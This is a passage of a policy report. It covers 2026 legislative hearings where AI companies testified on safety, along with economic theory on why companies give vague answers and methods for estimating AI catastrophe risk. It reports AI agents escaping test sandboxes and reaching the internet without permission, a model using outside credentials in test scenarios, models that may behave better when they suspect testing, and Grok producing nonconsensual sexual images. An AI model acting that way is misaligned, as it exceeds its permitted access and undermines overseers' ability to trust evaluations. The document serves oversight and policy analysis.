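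The limit is more severe for Meta, which has released models for anyone to download and run. In 2023, when Larter worked for Microsoft, a House of Lords committee had asked both Sherman and Larter whether their companies could recall a model found to be unsafe. Sherman said that it depended "on what the technology is and how it's being used", then talked about guidance for the businesses that deploy models. PC Gamer's *Microsoft and Meta bosses were asked outright by a UK government committee* reports that Larter did not respond, though the session was short of time. Sherman could have answered plainly that Meta can stop distributing a model but cannot retrieve the copies people already have.

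The table applies the five labels to the answers from both hearings. It relies on press accounts, which tend to favour the sharpest exchanges. A dash means those accounts quote no answer from the company, though it may have given one.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York: how likely is the worst case? | Redirected (its published reports) | Direct (does not know) | Refused (no rigorous basis) | Refused (would be imprecise) |
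| New York: will you withhold a model that fails an internal or outside test? | – | Partial (if OpenAI considers it unsafe) | – | – |
| New York: who is liable for serious harm? | – | – | Redirected (existing law still applies) | – |
| London: should safety rules be mandatory? | Direct (yes) | Direct (some of them) | Redirected (work on standards) | Redirected (existing regulators) |
| London: should incident reporting be mandatory? | – | Direct (yes, as a first step) | – | – |
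| London: would you withdraw a model if an agency warned you? | Direct (yes, on convincing evidence) | Partial (would investigate and could stop it) | – | – |

Witnesses answered more directly at the unsworn London hearing than at the sworn one in New York, probably because the London questions were easier for them. A policy executive can state the company's view of a proposed law in one sentence, but in New York Menin wanted a probability that may not exist and a promise with no exceptions.

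### SpaceXAI's month of delay

Menin subpoenaed SpaceXAI on 28 September, after the company ignored the council's letter. SpaceXAI then replied that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend the hearing, CBS News reported. No one from the company appeared at the hearing on 5 October. The witnesses included Jess Asato, a British MP in a legal dispute with SpaceXAI, who alleges that the company's chatbot, Grok, generated explicit images and videos of her without her consent.

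After a letter and a subpoena failed to secure SpaceXAI's testimony, the council gave formal notice that it would ask the New York State Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name, to enforce the subpoena. SpaceXAI then asked for a meeting and agreed to testify, according to EFE's *SpaceX testifica ante el Concejo Municipal de Nueva York sobre los riesgos de la IA*. Menin said the company agreed two days after the council announced its plan to go to court, TVN24 reported in *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI*.

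On 16 October, about a month after Menin's first letter, Gabriela Castillo Madrid of SpaceXAI's government affairs staff appeared by video before the council's Committee on Technology. Devin Kim, a former employee who alleges that the company fired him for raising safety concerns about Grok, also testified. Kim said only three of SpaceXAI's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training during his time there. Castillo Madrid testified under oath that she did not know about his dismissal or allegations, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

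She may well have been telling the truth, and companies are normally careful about disputes with former employees. But her ignorance was unlike Dwyer's, because SpaceXAI certainly knows whether it dismissed Kim and how many people work on safety, whereas possibly nobody at OpenAI knows the chance of a catastrophe. SpaceXAI's reply about the dismissal and staffing therefore counts as absent, even though its witness spoke. Kim's staffing figure remains one person's account, because the company neither confirmed nor corrected it.

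Menin then demonstrated to the committee that Grok could produce a sexualised image of her within seconds. Castillo Madrid said that the safety team could investigate the incident but did not directly address the images, BKReader reports. A useful answer would have explained why the safeguards had just failed. Menin called the company's testimony not credible, according to ABC Color's *Nueva York considera "inaceptables" las explicaciones de SpaceX sobre los riesgos de su IA* (2026).

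The witness the council subpoenaed gave very little information. American civil courts address this problem by requiring a company that receives a list of topics in a lawsuit to prepare its witness to testify to what the company knows, not only what the witness knows personally. A legislature could ask for the same thing by listing its topics in the subpoena and calling back a witness who cannot discuss them.

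### Policy staff, short turns and former employees

Most of the October witnesses worked in policy or government affairs. They were suited to questions about proposed laws, and probably had more authority to speak for their companies than an engineer would, but they were much less suited to questions about what happened in a test or how many people work on safety. Despite his expertise, Graham did not give a figure either, though he could describe how Anthropic tries to estimate risk.

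In London, the four companies had one hour between them, according to the running order in UK Parliament's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). If each had answered all ten questions, there would have been 90 seconds for each question and answer. New York's hearing lasted nearly ten hours, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety*, but it was open to all 51 council members and had many other witnesses. A longer hearing does not help much if each questioner moves to a new subject after one vague reply.

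An earlier session in Parliament shows the effect of a follow-up question. On 25 February 2026, MPs and peers questioned Sherman of Meta and Ginny Badanes of Microsoft. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) records the exchange word for word, in a transcript that neither side had yet had a chance to correct. Chi Onwurah, a guest at the session, asked what responsibility each company had for the impact and outputs of its AI. Sherman spoke for more than 300 words about training data, monitoring and the "immense responsibility" that Meta felt.

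Onwurah then restated Sherman's long, general answer as a position: "you see yourselves as responsible for the impacts and outputs of the artificial intelligence". The transcript shows no objection from Sherman before she turned to Badanes. Her sentence can be quoted back to Meta, although Sherman's silence was not quite an admission.

The companies' answers clearly differ in the same transcript. Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, asked whether he could legitimately expect to know when AI had produced a result that helped or harmed him. Sherman said that transparency was very important and described how Meta labels its chatbots and explains its news feed. Badanes said that people should know when AI "materially shapes an outcome that affects their rights", a standard a lawmaker could put into a bill.

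Sherman also praised Britain in February for relying on government agencies with expertise in their own sectors. In October he made much the same point when MPs were asking about binding rules. There is nothing wrong with a consistent message, but a committee that had read the February transcript could have expected his answer and planned a follow-up question. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that both executives also welcomed more consistent rules between countries. A company can support that without accepting any particular rule in the country where it is testifying.

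The London committee heard from four former employees of AI companies an hour before it heard from the companies. It then put the former employees' evidence to the company witnesses, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). This let MPs ask about recent, specific claims, and such questions are harder to deflect than general ones about safety. It also left the companies little time to check the claims with colleagues in California, where it was 7 a.m. when their witnesses began.

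The company witnesses had another reason to be guarded. According to Infobae, Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, told *Wired* that the session was meant to expose the differences between the companies and show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. A witness who suspects the chair has already reached a conclusion may expect a candid answer to be used only as evidence for it.

Byrne's committee has promised to revisit unanswered questions, and New York's technology committee plans to send more letters. Letters are a better way to get facts that a policy executive did not know, because the company has time to ask engineers who know them.

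## Why might a company choose a vague answer?

Lawmakers who asked AI companies for facts in 2026 often got generalities, sometimes because the company did not have the facts. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied why a company that does have them might withhold or blur them, even when its listeners suspect it of doing so. Surprisingly, in their simplest model almost no company stays silent.

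### The argument that silence cannot last

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument in 1981, and economists call it unravelling. Imagine many AI companies whose safety quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own quality and can prove it for free. A regulator estimates each company's quality as well as it can, and every company wants a high estimate.

If no company speaks, the regulator's best estimate for each one is the average, 50. That is too low for a company at 80, so it publishes its proof, as does every other company above 50. The regulator can now infer that the silent companies are below 50, and lowers its estimate for them to 25. Companies between 25 and 50 then have a reason to publish too.

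| Step | Companies still silent | Their average quality | Companies that now gain by speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 100 | 50 | Above 50 |
| 2 | 0 to 50 | 25 | 25 to 50 |
| 3 | 0 to 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 to 25 |
| 4 | 0 to 12.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 to 12.5 |

The halving continues until only a company at zero has nothing to gain by disclosing. The steps don't have to happen one at a time, because each company can work out the end result in advance.

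A regulator can get companies to disclose information without a subpoena if they expect it to assume the worst about whatever they leave out. This effect is called unravelling. It didn't happen with the House letters of August 2026, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave a count of boundary violations. If it had, both companies would have expected lawmakers to assume that a missing count was very high, and the one with the lower count would have quickly published it.

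One reason is that the argument holds only if the audience's low opinion hurts the company. A regulator that can block a product can hurt it, but a group of minority lawmakers hardly can. Safety also has many parts, so a company can publish a good result on biological weapons and leave out a poor one on hacking, and a reader may not notice the gap. Kartik (2008) points out in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* that the argument also assumes a company can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Economists have spent four decades relaxing assumptions like these, and each change makes it rational for some companies to stay silent.

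### When speaking has a price

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure. Suppose a company loses 10 points by proving its quality, whatever that quality is. If every company below 20 stays silent, the silent group averages 10, so a company at 20 gets 10 whether it speaks or not. A company at 30 speaks, because that leaves it with 20. Speaking would leave a company at 15 with only 5, so it stays silent.

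Companies below 20 therefore stay silent. That threshold is twice the cost, so a cost of 25 would silence half of all companies. The regulator correctly estimates that the silent companies average 10, but it cannot tell a company at 2 from one at 18, which benefits the company at 2.

In Verrecchia's model, the cost of disclosure is the same for every company, and everyone knows what it is. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, let the cost vary between companies and assume that each company alone knows its own. This is closer to the position of an AI developer, which knows far better than a senator does what a rival could learn from a given answer. An outsider then cannot tell whether a company is silent because it has bad news or because its disclosure cost is high, so companies with bad news can pass for companies with high costs.

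Companies may still disclose when disclosure has a cost. Bertomeu and colleagues show that unravelling can survive a moderate cost if terrible outcomes are common enough, because the audience then thinks so badly of silent companies that companies do better by speaking. The cost can even be negative if a company faces a penalty for saying nothing. When they fitted their model to companies' earnings forecasts, they found that managers had volunteered a good deal of bad news, which a fixed-cost model rules out. OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face attack is a similar case. The attack was already public, and further silence might well have hurt the company more than the embarrassing dates did.

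### When the company may not know

Ronald Dye found a different gap in the argument in 1985. Suppose disclosure is free again, but half of the companies do not know their own quality and cannot prove that they don't know. The regulator cannot tell these companies from the ones hiding a low score, because both groups stay silent.

Suppose 100 ignorant companies, with an average quality of 50, stay silent. Of 100 informed companies, the 41 or so with the lowest quality also stay silent, and these average about 21. All the silent companies together then average about 41. Outsiders can't tell which silent companies are informed, so an informed company below 41 looks better by staying silent than by telling the truth.

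If q is the share of ignorant companies and t is the quality below which informed ones hide, then q(50 − t) = (1 − q)t²/200. The left side is how much the ignorant companies raise the average quality of silent companies above t, and the right side is how much the hiding companies lower it below t. If half of companies are ignorant, t is 41.4. If only one in ten is ignorant, t falls to about 24.

Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) call the advantage that silent companies get in Verrecchia's and Dye's models a "benefit of doubt". The two effects also add up, and Bertomeu and colleagues give an equation that combines them. If disclosure costs 10 and half the companies are ignorant, informed companies with a value below about 52 stay silent, including some that are slightly better than average.

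An AI company that claims ignorance about its models may well be telling the truth, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic caught its escaping agents in time in 2026. Because the claim is believable, a company that does know can more easily use it as an excuse. Dye treated ignorance as luck, but an AI developer partly chooses it. Anthropic learned of its three incidents only because it went back through its old test runs. A developer that never looked would have had nothing to report, and its denial would have sounded just as sincere. Laws that require companies to keep and review records therefore produce facts and make ignorance a weaker excuse.

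### When nobody can check the answer

In all of these models, a company that speaks proves what it says, but much of what AI companies tell lawmakers comes without proof. It takes no effort to say that safeguards are strong or that the company takes a risk seriously, and such statements give lawmakers nothing to check. Economists call this cheap talk, and Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much of it a sensible listener can believe.

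Suppose a company's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The company knows its quality and can send a lawmaker any message it likes. The lawmaker then chooses how much to trust the company, also from 0 to 1, and wants that trust to match the company's quality. The company wants the lawmaker's trust to be 0.1 higher than its quality. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the trust the lawmaker chooses and the level that side wants.

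Exact figures cannot stay informative in this case. If the lawmaker believed them, a company whose true figure was 0.5 would report 0.6. Once the lawmaker learned to subtract 0.1, companies would start adding more.

Vague words can stay credible because a company that moves up to the next word must claim to be much safer. Suppose companies below 0.3 say "unsafe" and all others say "safe". The lawmaker then sets trust at the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "unsafe" and 0.65 for "safe". A company at 0.2 wants to be trusted at 0.3. Saying "unsafe" gets it 0.15 too little trust, but saying "safe" gets it 0.35 too much, so it admits to being unsafe. The boundary is at 0.3 because a company there wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65.

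The company can use at most two words here, because a company at the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between the words for them. That requires each range to be 0.4 wider than the one below it, which is four times the company's bias. Two ranges of 0.3 and 0.7 fill the scale, but three would need widths of at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than 1. If the company wanted to look only 0.05 safer than it is, three words would be possible. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the lawmaker learns nothing from the company's answer.

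In this model, a vague answer is the most that the two sides can communicate. A company at 0.95 has to use the same word as one at 0.35, because the company at 0.35 would copy any stronger word. A general assurance is therefore poor evidence either that a company is safe or that it has something to hide.

In practice, companies can rarely lie without any risk. Lying to Congress can be a crime, and logs or former employees may later show that a witness's testimony was false. Kartik studied what happens when lying has consequences for the speaker, for example because an auditor may check the claim and impose a penalty. In his model, almost everyone still exaggerates, and listeners discount what they hear. Lower-quality companies each make a different claim, so a listener can work out how good each one is, but the better companies cluster at the highest claims, which makes them harder to tell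 apart. Listeners underrate a company that states its quality exactly, because they expect exaggeration and discount its claim too. As the consequences of lying become more severe, companies exaggerate less and their answers come close to the truth.

### What a plain answer can cost an AI company

The most obvious reason is the risk of lawsuits. Senator Hawley asked OpenAI who had decided to continue its tests after detecting the agents' behaviour, and why. A full answer would show what a manager knew and when, which a lawyer for an injured company would need to argue negligence. American courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it. But under federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff usually cannot use safety measures that a company adopted after an accident to prove negligence.

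A company that follows its lawyers' advice will therefore write at length about new safeguards and briefly about old decisions. OpenAI's letter to the House Democrats leaned that way, although the Democrats had also asked about preventing a recurrence. The caution isn't always self-serving, because an engineer's early guess about a cause may be wrong and is hard to retract once it is in a letter to Congress.

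Security gives a company a reason to delay some details and to choose who gets them first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models how a developer should release an AI system that both attackers and defenders could use. Defenders benefit from a head start because they have to build and test a patch, while attackers only have to exploit the flaw. In the paper's model, giving defenders early access works better than withholding the system entirely. Similar reasoning applies to details of how an agent got through a barrier. The company should tell affected organisations and government security agencies promptly, and the public once the hole is closed. Security doesn't justify withholding the number or dates of incidents, because attackers can do little with them.

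Companies also know that the people questioning them are drafting rules. If a witness says that the company could shut down a model within an hour, a bill may require it to do so, even in the worst conditions. A precise answer also reveals how strict a rule the company could accept, which a negotiator would normally keep private. OpenAI's witness in London supported mandatory incident reporting without saying which incidents, which left the burdensome part of the policy undecided. Companies also have a better reason for caution, because a limit that a policy executive improvises at a hearing could end up in a badly designed law.

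A public answer also reaches investors, customers, regulators and plaintiffs, who want different things. Philip Bond and Yao Zeng, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018), explain how these differences alone can keep a company quiet if it dislikes risk and is unsure what its audience wants. Their example is a company selling securities to investors who may prefer either steady or volatile earnings. A company whose earnings are very steady or very volatile would please one kind of investor and put off the other, so it says nothing, while companies in the middle disclose theirs. They cite research that found top business schools least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools most likely.

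A model's skill at hacking may impress investors and alarm regulators. A company with an exceptionally skilled model therefore has the most to lose from saying so to an audience that includes both.

### Trade secrets and share offerings

There have been too few AI hearings to measure how much trade secrets or a coming share sale affect what companies say. Earnings calls, in which executives of listed companies take questions from financial analysts, provide far more data. In *Non-answers during conference calls*, Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2019) searched about two million answers given between 2002 and 2015 for phrases such as "we do not disclose those numbers" and "I don't know". To build the search, they had people label 1,796 answers, used 1,296 of them to write the search patterns, and tested the patterns on the other 500.

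About 11% of answers contained a non-answer. Executives refused to answer in 8.2%, said they were unable to in 3.6%, and offered to talk after the call in 0.2%. The overall rate hardly changed from year to year.

The 11% figure is rough. In the test, the search missed about a fifth of the real non-answers, and about four in ten of the answers it flagged were false alarms. It counted an honest "I don't know" as a non-answer, though that can be a direct answer. It also could not detect a change of subject. Adobe's chief executive once answered a question about high Australian prices by talking about a different product, and Gow and colleagues acknowledge that their search would miss this.

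Within the same call, a question that named a product or an organisation was about 6.5 percentage points more likely to get a non-answer, and the gap was slightly larger where competition was stronger. To test whether competition was the cause, the researchers looked at industries facing a surge of imports from China. They predicted each surge from Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, which the behaviour of American executives was unlikely to affect. Executives in the harder-hit industries gave more non-answers, as we would expect if they were protecting trade secrets. AI developers compete fiercely and hire each other's staff, so they have at least as much reason to protect theirs.

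Companies that were about to raise money answered more questions overall, presumably because investors pay less for a company they cannot assess. But executives were about 6 percentage points more likely to leave a question unanswered if it was about future performance, and this gap grew by about a point shortly before an offering of shares or debt, when a wrong forecast is more likely to bring a lawsuit. An AI company preparing to sell shares may likewise talk freely about its current safeguards and say little about whether its next model will be safe.

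The published version, *Non‐Answers During Conference Calls* (2021), found that executives also gave more non-answers to questions that were negative, uncertain, complex or detailed. Lawmakers' questions about AI accidents are usually all four. But such questions are also harder to answer honestly, so the finding doesn't show whether executives gave non-answers because they were reluctant or because the questions were difficult.

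### Do listeners notice?

A company can give vague answers with little consequence only if its audience accepts them, and professional investors do not. In *Analysis of earnings calls*, Wöbbeking examined 1.2 million answers and found that a company's share price fell shortly after its managers dodged questions or gave muddled answers.

Other listeners are less suspicious of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in which one player could disclose or withhold a fact and the other had to guess it. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the guessers were not suspicious enough when a fact was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. On average, the informed players had judged this correctly, so withholding bad news made sense for them. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a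 Flaw?*, note that such experiments have mostly involved one fact at a time, while in practice people often care about several.

In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton (2011) tested what happens when a speaker answers a different question from the one asked. In four experiments, people watched or listened to a mock political debate in which one speaker always gave the same answer about universal health care, and only the question changed. Afterwards, they picked from four options the question the moderator had asked him.

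When the question was about health care, 85% of the participants in the first experiment remembered it. When it was about illegal drugs, 45% did, and most of the others thought it had been about health care. Guessing would have given 25%. Among participants told to check whether the speakers answered the question, 69% remembered it, compared with 39% of those given no particular instructions.

The dodge worked only when the question the speaker answered was similar to the one he was asked. In the second experiment, 70% of listeners noticed when he responded to a question about the War on Terror by talking about health care, and they rated him 2.75 out of 6 for qualities such as honesty and likeability. He scored 3.46 when he answered the question he was asked and 3.28 when he dodged the drugs question, a difference that could be due to chance.

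In the third experiment, the speaker got a higher rating when he fluently answered the wrong question (3.24) than when he answered the right one with pauses and "um"s (2.78). An honest witness who stumbles may therefore make a worse impression than one who smoothly avoids the question.

In the fourth experiment, keeping the question on the screen during the answer raised the share of participants who remembered it after a dodge from 39% to 88%. A legislature that broadcasts its hearings could caption each answer with the question at almost no cost. The caption has to be exact. Rogers and Norton warn that a vague one, such as "the economy", could make a dodge easier.

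These participants were spectators with nothing at stake, and they heard each answer once. Committee members have staff, transcripts and the chance to ask again, so they should do better. Members of the public watching a hearing are in much the same position as the participants.

### Telling strategy from ignorance

If a company is vague only because it lacks information, it should be as vague about flattering facts as about unflattering ones. Being precise about the first and vague about the second is therefore a warning sign. OpenAI gave the House Democrats an exact time limit for checking an alert, but did not say how many times its models had earlier reached the internet without permission. This suggests selective vagueness but doesn't prove it, because a time limit is a rule already written down, while a count requires defining an incident and going through the records.

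A company that is still investigating can be specific about what it does not know. It can say which records it has not yet read, why the work is slow, and when it expects to finish. A company that is only stalling has reason to avoid such statements because they can be checked.

Lawmakers can compare companies as well. Anthropic's review of its test runs showed that a developer can count at least its serious test escapes, so a rival that says it cannot should explain how its records differ. Lawmakers can also look at when a company becomes vague. Executives on earnings calls became more guarded about the future just before a share offering, though they probably knew no less about it then.

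A committee can also offer to remove whatever problem the company says a detailed answer would cause, for example by accepting a redacted document or holding a closed session. If the company accepts, it shows that its reason was real. If it still refuses, it had another reason, perhaps a legitimate one such as a pending lawsuit, and the committee can ask for that reason.

The strongest sign of why a company was vague comes when a court or regulator gains the power to check its answers. As Kartik's model predicts, a company that has been exaggerating or holding back should then become more exact, while one that never had the information will still have little to give. But a company under a legal order will also search harder, so a fuller answer alone does not prove that it was hiding anything. The dates on its documents help settle this. If the company hands over a list of incidents that its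 staff compiled in June, it could have used that list to answer a letter in August. If they compiled the list after the order arrived, this shows only that the company could have found out earlier.

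## Can companies give the risk figures lawmakers ask for?

Among the company witnesses in New York, Google's Alice Friend thought the science was too weak to give a precise figure for the chance of catastrophe, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer thought the figure was irrelevant, and Anthropic's Logan Graham pointed to published estimates. Friend was right about precision, but regulators of other dangerous technologies have long expected numbers for disasters that have never happened.

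### How engineers put a number on a rare disaster

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites risk limits from aviation and nuclear power. In aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. No manufacturer can test an aircraft for that long, about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

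The first large calculation of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study's two main tools. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree starts from a first fault, such as a loss of coolant, and works forward through each safety system that might stop the accident or fail to stop it. Engineers then assign a probability to each branch and combine the probabilities.

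Suppose a reactor overheats only if two pumps both fail, and each pump fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000. But if the pumps share a power supply that fails 1 time in 1,000, the reactor overheats about 11 times in 10,000. Engineers therefore need to know both how often each part fails and what could disable several parts at once.

Pumps and valves have long service records, but a language model has no separate parts with known failure rates. Jackson and colleagues add that the method assumes engineers can list most kinds of failure in advance, which is a poor assumption for a model that people use for almost anything. Companies also release new models every few months, so a failure record soon describes a system that few people still use. Copies of one model share its flaws, much as the two pumps share a power supply, so ten copies checking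 one another offer less protection than ten unrelated safeguards.

AI also has no agreed level of acceptable risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that society has never settled how much risk from AI it will accept, so developers can use the language of safety engineering without meeting its standards. Instead of risk limits, developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger stronger safeguards.

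Capability is easier to measure than risk. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The harm that skill causes depends on who can use the model, what they attack and how quickly defenders, who can use the same skill, fix the flaws.

### What a clean test record can prove

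A developer that cannot calculate a model's risk from its parts can still test the whole model and count the failures. If the model's true failure rate were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. A developer whose model passes all 300 can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

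| Tests without a failure | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 141,006 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

The third row uses the number of past runs that Anthropic reviewed in the summer of 2026. Anthropic found three incidents in those runs, so its record supports a weaker claim than the one in the table. Even a perfect record would have left considerable risk. At a failure rate of 1 in 47,000, a company that launched 10,000 agents in one exercise, as OpenAI did, would have about a one in five chance of at least one failure, assuming the agents failed independently.

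The rule works only if the tests resemble real use. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment), and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The drop is good evidence of improvement, but the 3.1% figure does not estimate how often the model would do this in ordinary work, where it would seldom need to escape. The real rate could also be higher than tests suggest, since a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual.

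No one can test for the catastrophe itself either. A company can count how often a model takes an early step towards one, such as leaving its sandbox, but someone still has to estimate how often that step would lead to catastrophe.

### Estimates that differ tenfold

Researchers have tried to fill that gap with expert judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable hackers. For each kind, it multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does.

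In a made-up example, 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 of damage, for a total of $10 million a year. If all four figures are really twice as high, the total is $160 million, so modest errors in the inputs become a large error in the result.

Murray and colleagues first estimated the damage without AI, using case studies and intelligence on past attacks. They then asked how each figure would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Each gave a best guess, a high and a low value, and a level of confidence, then discussed disagreements and revised the estimates. Each expert had to make 50 estimates for that scenario alone, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet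 4.5 to play five different experts for the other scenarios. Finally, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws values from these ranges to produce a spread of possible damage.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of autumn 2025 increased the expected damage. Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. Because these estimates are multiplied together, the human experts' figure for the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' figure. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They published them so that experts could see where they disagree.

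Cybercrime suits this method because attacks happen constantly, even if many victims keep quiet about them, whereas there is no comparable history of people losing control of an AI system. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on the best way to model AI risk. They also examined an alternative, the Bayesian network, which is a diagram of causes in which each probability depends on others. It could estimate the chance that a risk crosses a set limit, and a government could tie a pause or an audit to that limit. New test results can update the estimate, but a single factor with ten yes-or-no causes can require 1,024 separate probabilities, and experts would have to guess most of them.

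All this supports Friend's reluctance to give a precise figure. But an estimate that might be wrong by a factor of ten can still distinguish a risk of 1 in 10 from one of 1 in 10,000. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using subjective probabilities where experts cannot agree on a likelihood, so that the uncertainty is at least visible.

### What does "low" mean in a risk report?

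Anthropic publishes its risk estimates mostly in words. In February, its *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of sabotage by the company's own models "very low but not negligible". It rated help with new chemical or biological weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". On the danger of AI automating research, the company wrote, "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood", which is close to Google's position.

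The numbers in the February report come mainly from tests. In one trial, people using Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63% on a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, about 2.5 times the 25% scored by people with only the internet. Anthropic's threshold was 2.8 times, which would have required a score of 70%. The margin of error on the 63% was 13 points, so the trial could not show whether the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had already put the model under stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out the need for them.

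In another set of tests, a score below 0.6 would have helped rule out the possibility that Claude Opus 4.6 could match a junior AI researcher. The model scored 0.613. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as very low, partly because none of the 16 staff it surveyed thought the model was likely to be able to replace such a researcher within three months. Using other evidence was reasonable, but it means that crossing the threshold did not decide the rating.

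Verbal risk ratings are also hard to compare over time. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) called the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". By September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 put the risk of catastrophic harm at "low rather than very low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the summer's incidents. It deserves credit for raising its own risk rating, but a reader cannot tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

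The rating had come from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that Anthropic considered three kinds of misalignment and treated the risk from each as the product of three factors. Most of the factors have a rating such as "low" or "somewhat low", and one has none. Readers can't multiply these ratings without knowing what probabilities they stand for. If "low" means 1 in 10, three low factors give a risk of 1 in 1,000, but if it means 1 in 100, they give 1 in a million. Anthropic could fix much of this problem by publishing the range of probabilities it has in mind for each word.

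Experts can also agree about the risk but disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Lawmakers should also ask what a rating is relative to. Anthropic assesses both the risk its systems add to the risk from other developers and the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices. A company that reported only the added risk could truthfully call it low even if the industry as a whole was dangerous.

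### Personal estimates, and whether the number matters

Individual researchers are more willing to give figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Izaguirre reported that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, told the New York council that humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control to AI on the current path. The two estimates are compatible because losing control might not lead to extinction. Both are also compatible with Anthropic's rating of "low", which covers only models the company already has, not everything developers may build later.

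Nobody can check such estimates against a track record. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days, we can check whether it rained on about ten of them, but there is no similar set of past AI catastrophes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may also give too much weight to a recent, prominent failure. Both estimates came within three months of the Hugging Face disclosure. A lawmaker should not put either figure into a cost-benefit calculation as if it were a measurement. The estimates do show that some people who have worked closely on these systems think the danger is far from remote. A committee could reasonably ask Anthropic whether it thinks Hubinger is wrong, and why.

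Dwyer had a point that 1% and 20% lead to the same answer for a government deciding whether to act at all. A 1% risk is 100 times the level that Britain's nuclear regulator calls unacceptable, and that level applies to deaths from a single plant, not a global catastrophe. But if 1% is too high, the "extremely strong case" for human control that Dwyer wanted before any training would have to show that the risk is well below 1%, and lawmakers could ask how far below. A number also matters when choosing safeguards because, as Murray and colleagues point out, a company that does not measure risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce it.

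### Questions with exact answers

Companies can count what has already happened without a theory of how a catastrophe would occur. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August report disclosed that the filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. The figure does not show how many of those exchanges were dangerous, but lawmakers can use it to ask how many concerned biology and why nobody turned the filters on sooner.

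The questions below have exact answers, and the last column lists what a lawmaker would need in order to interpret them.

| Subject | Question | Detail to request with it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | How many times did a model leave its test environment last year? | What counted as leaving, and how many runs could have done so |
| Tests | How many tests did this model take, and how many did it fail? | How the tests differed from ordinary use |
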